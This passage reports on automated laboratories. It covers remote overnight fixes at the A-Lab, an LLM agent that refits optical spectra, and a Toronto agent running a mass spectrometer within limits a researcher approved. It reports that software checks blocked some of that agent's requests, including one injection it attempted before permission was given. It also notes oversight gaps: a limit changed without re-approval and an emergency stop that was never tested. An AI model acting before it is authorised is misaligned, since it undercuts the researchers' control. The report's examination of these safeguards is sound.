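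### Running a laboratory overnight

Even laboratories with more automation than Nottingham has described need people to fix problems. In the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container can stop the work, and the robots cannot always restart it. Sisson (2026) reports in the Scientific American article *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a sleeping graduate student then receives an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to solve the problem. This is far less work than staying in the laboratory all night, but it does not fit the description in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* of a loop "entirely independent of human supervision".

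Ordinary equipment can cause difficulties too. Early on, the A-Lab team attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Sisson says that the laboratory now iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no measured baseline. The figure seems unlikely to refer to making samples. The A-Lab averaged six or seven samples a day under AlabOS. A researcher 100 times slower would need about 15 days per sample, but a person could load eight crucibles into one furnace and have all eight samples the next day.

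The 100-fold figure may describe complete rounds of making, measuring and deciding, which people often interrupt for other work. If so, it compares the laboratory with how researchers spend their weeks, and does not mean that the chemistry runs 100 times faster. The A-Lab also worked quickly, but its 2023 paper had to be corrected because of errors of interpretation.

Wu and colleagues studied a way to make remote repairs easier. Volunteers watched a camera feed and steered a robotic arm with a 3D mouse, a knob they could push, tilt and twist. They had to finish moving a glass vial after the arm had stopped halfway, put back a missing vial holder, and pick up a dropped vial. They tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled the tilting, but this result is preliminary because there were few volunteers. The study has a co-author in Nottingham's School of Computer Science but is separate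 from the coatings project.

An operator using remote control could pick up a crucible that had fallen onto the bench in a ceramics laboratory, but could do little about a salt solution that had flowed into the equipment below.

Other faults occur in the analysis. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), the usual software failed to extract a value from 20 of 203 optical spectra from a campaign to grow gallium oxide films. An agent based on a language model could adjust a few fitting settings within fixed limits and run the analysis again. It recovered 16 values and left the other four blank, which raised the share of usable spectra from 90 to 98 per cent. Leaving those four blank was as important as recovering the others, because a model that learns from invented numbers will make worse choices.

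### An agent with limited authority

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) described an AI agent with wider duties at the University of Toronto. The agent operated a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the compounds in a liquid and helps identify them by the mass of their ions. The goal was to find the best oxidant for making an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. People prepared a plate with 28 small wells, which held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

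Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the goal, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it could use. The researcher also had to switch on its permission to run experiments. The agent could then choose and submit measurements without approval for each one, but every request had to pass software checks before it reached the instrument.

The checks blocked or delayed 12 of the agent's 465 requests to its software tools. In one case, the agent had tried to inject a sample before the researcher gave permission. In others, it had tried to repeat a request or queue a well twice.

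The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. During that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This is a useful measure of unattended operation, although someone may have been watching without sending a message. The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as probable liquid-transfer failures.

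Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The next three gave only about 7 to 8 per cent as much product signal and were too close to rank. Two of them used up nearly all the starting material but made little of the intended compound, so an algorithm that scored oxidants only by how much starting material they used up would have rated them highly. Three chemists checked the agent's identification of the product, and a separately made reference sample confirmed it.

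About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the database without passing through the approval step. The agent stayed within its budget, but a limit that people can change without approval offers less protection than it appears to. The team did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

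Because the experiment measured every well, it could not show whether the agent made good choices. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the saved data with different limits on the number of injections, using the language model Claude Opus 5. The agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at the 21st injection. This was a single run, but it suggests that the limit a person sets can change how an agent searches as well as when it stops.

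Random order is a weak baseline on a plate with such a regular layout, and the team did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation. The agent also never chose a new reaction for a machine to carry out. Liu and colleagues propose having the agent choose new reactions as the next step, with an operator or approved automation preparing each sample.

Their software checks whether a request is within the agreed limits, but does not assess whether the chemistry is dangerous. A furnace laboratory that gave an agent similar authority would need additional rules, such as a maximum temperature for each material and a limit on the amount of nitrate in each run, because nitrates release so much gas.
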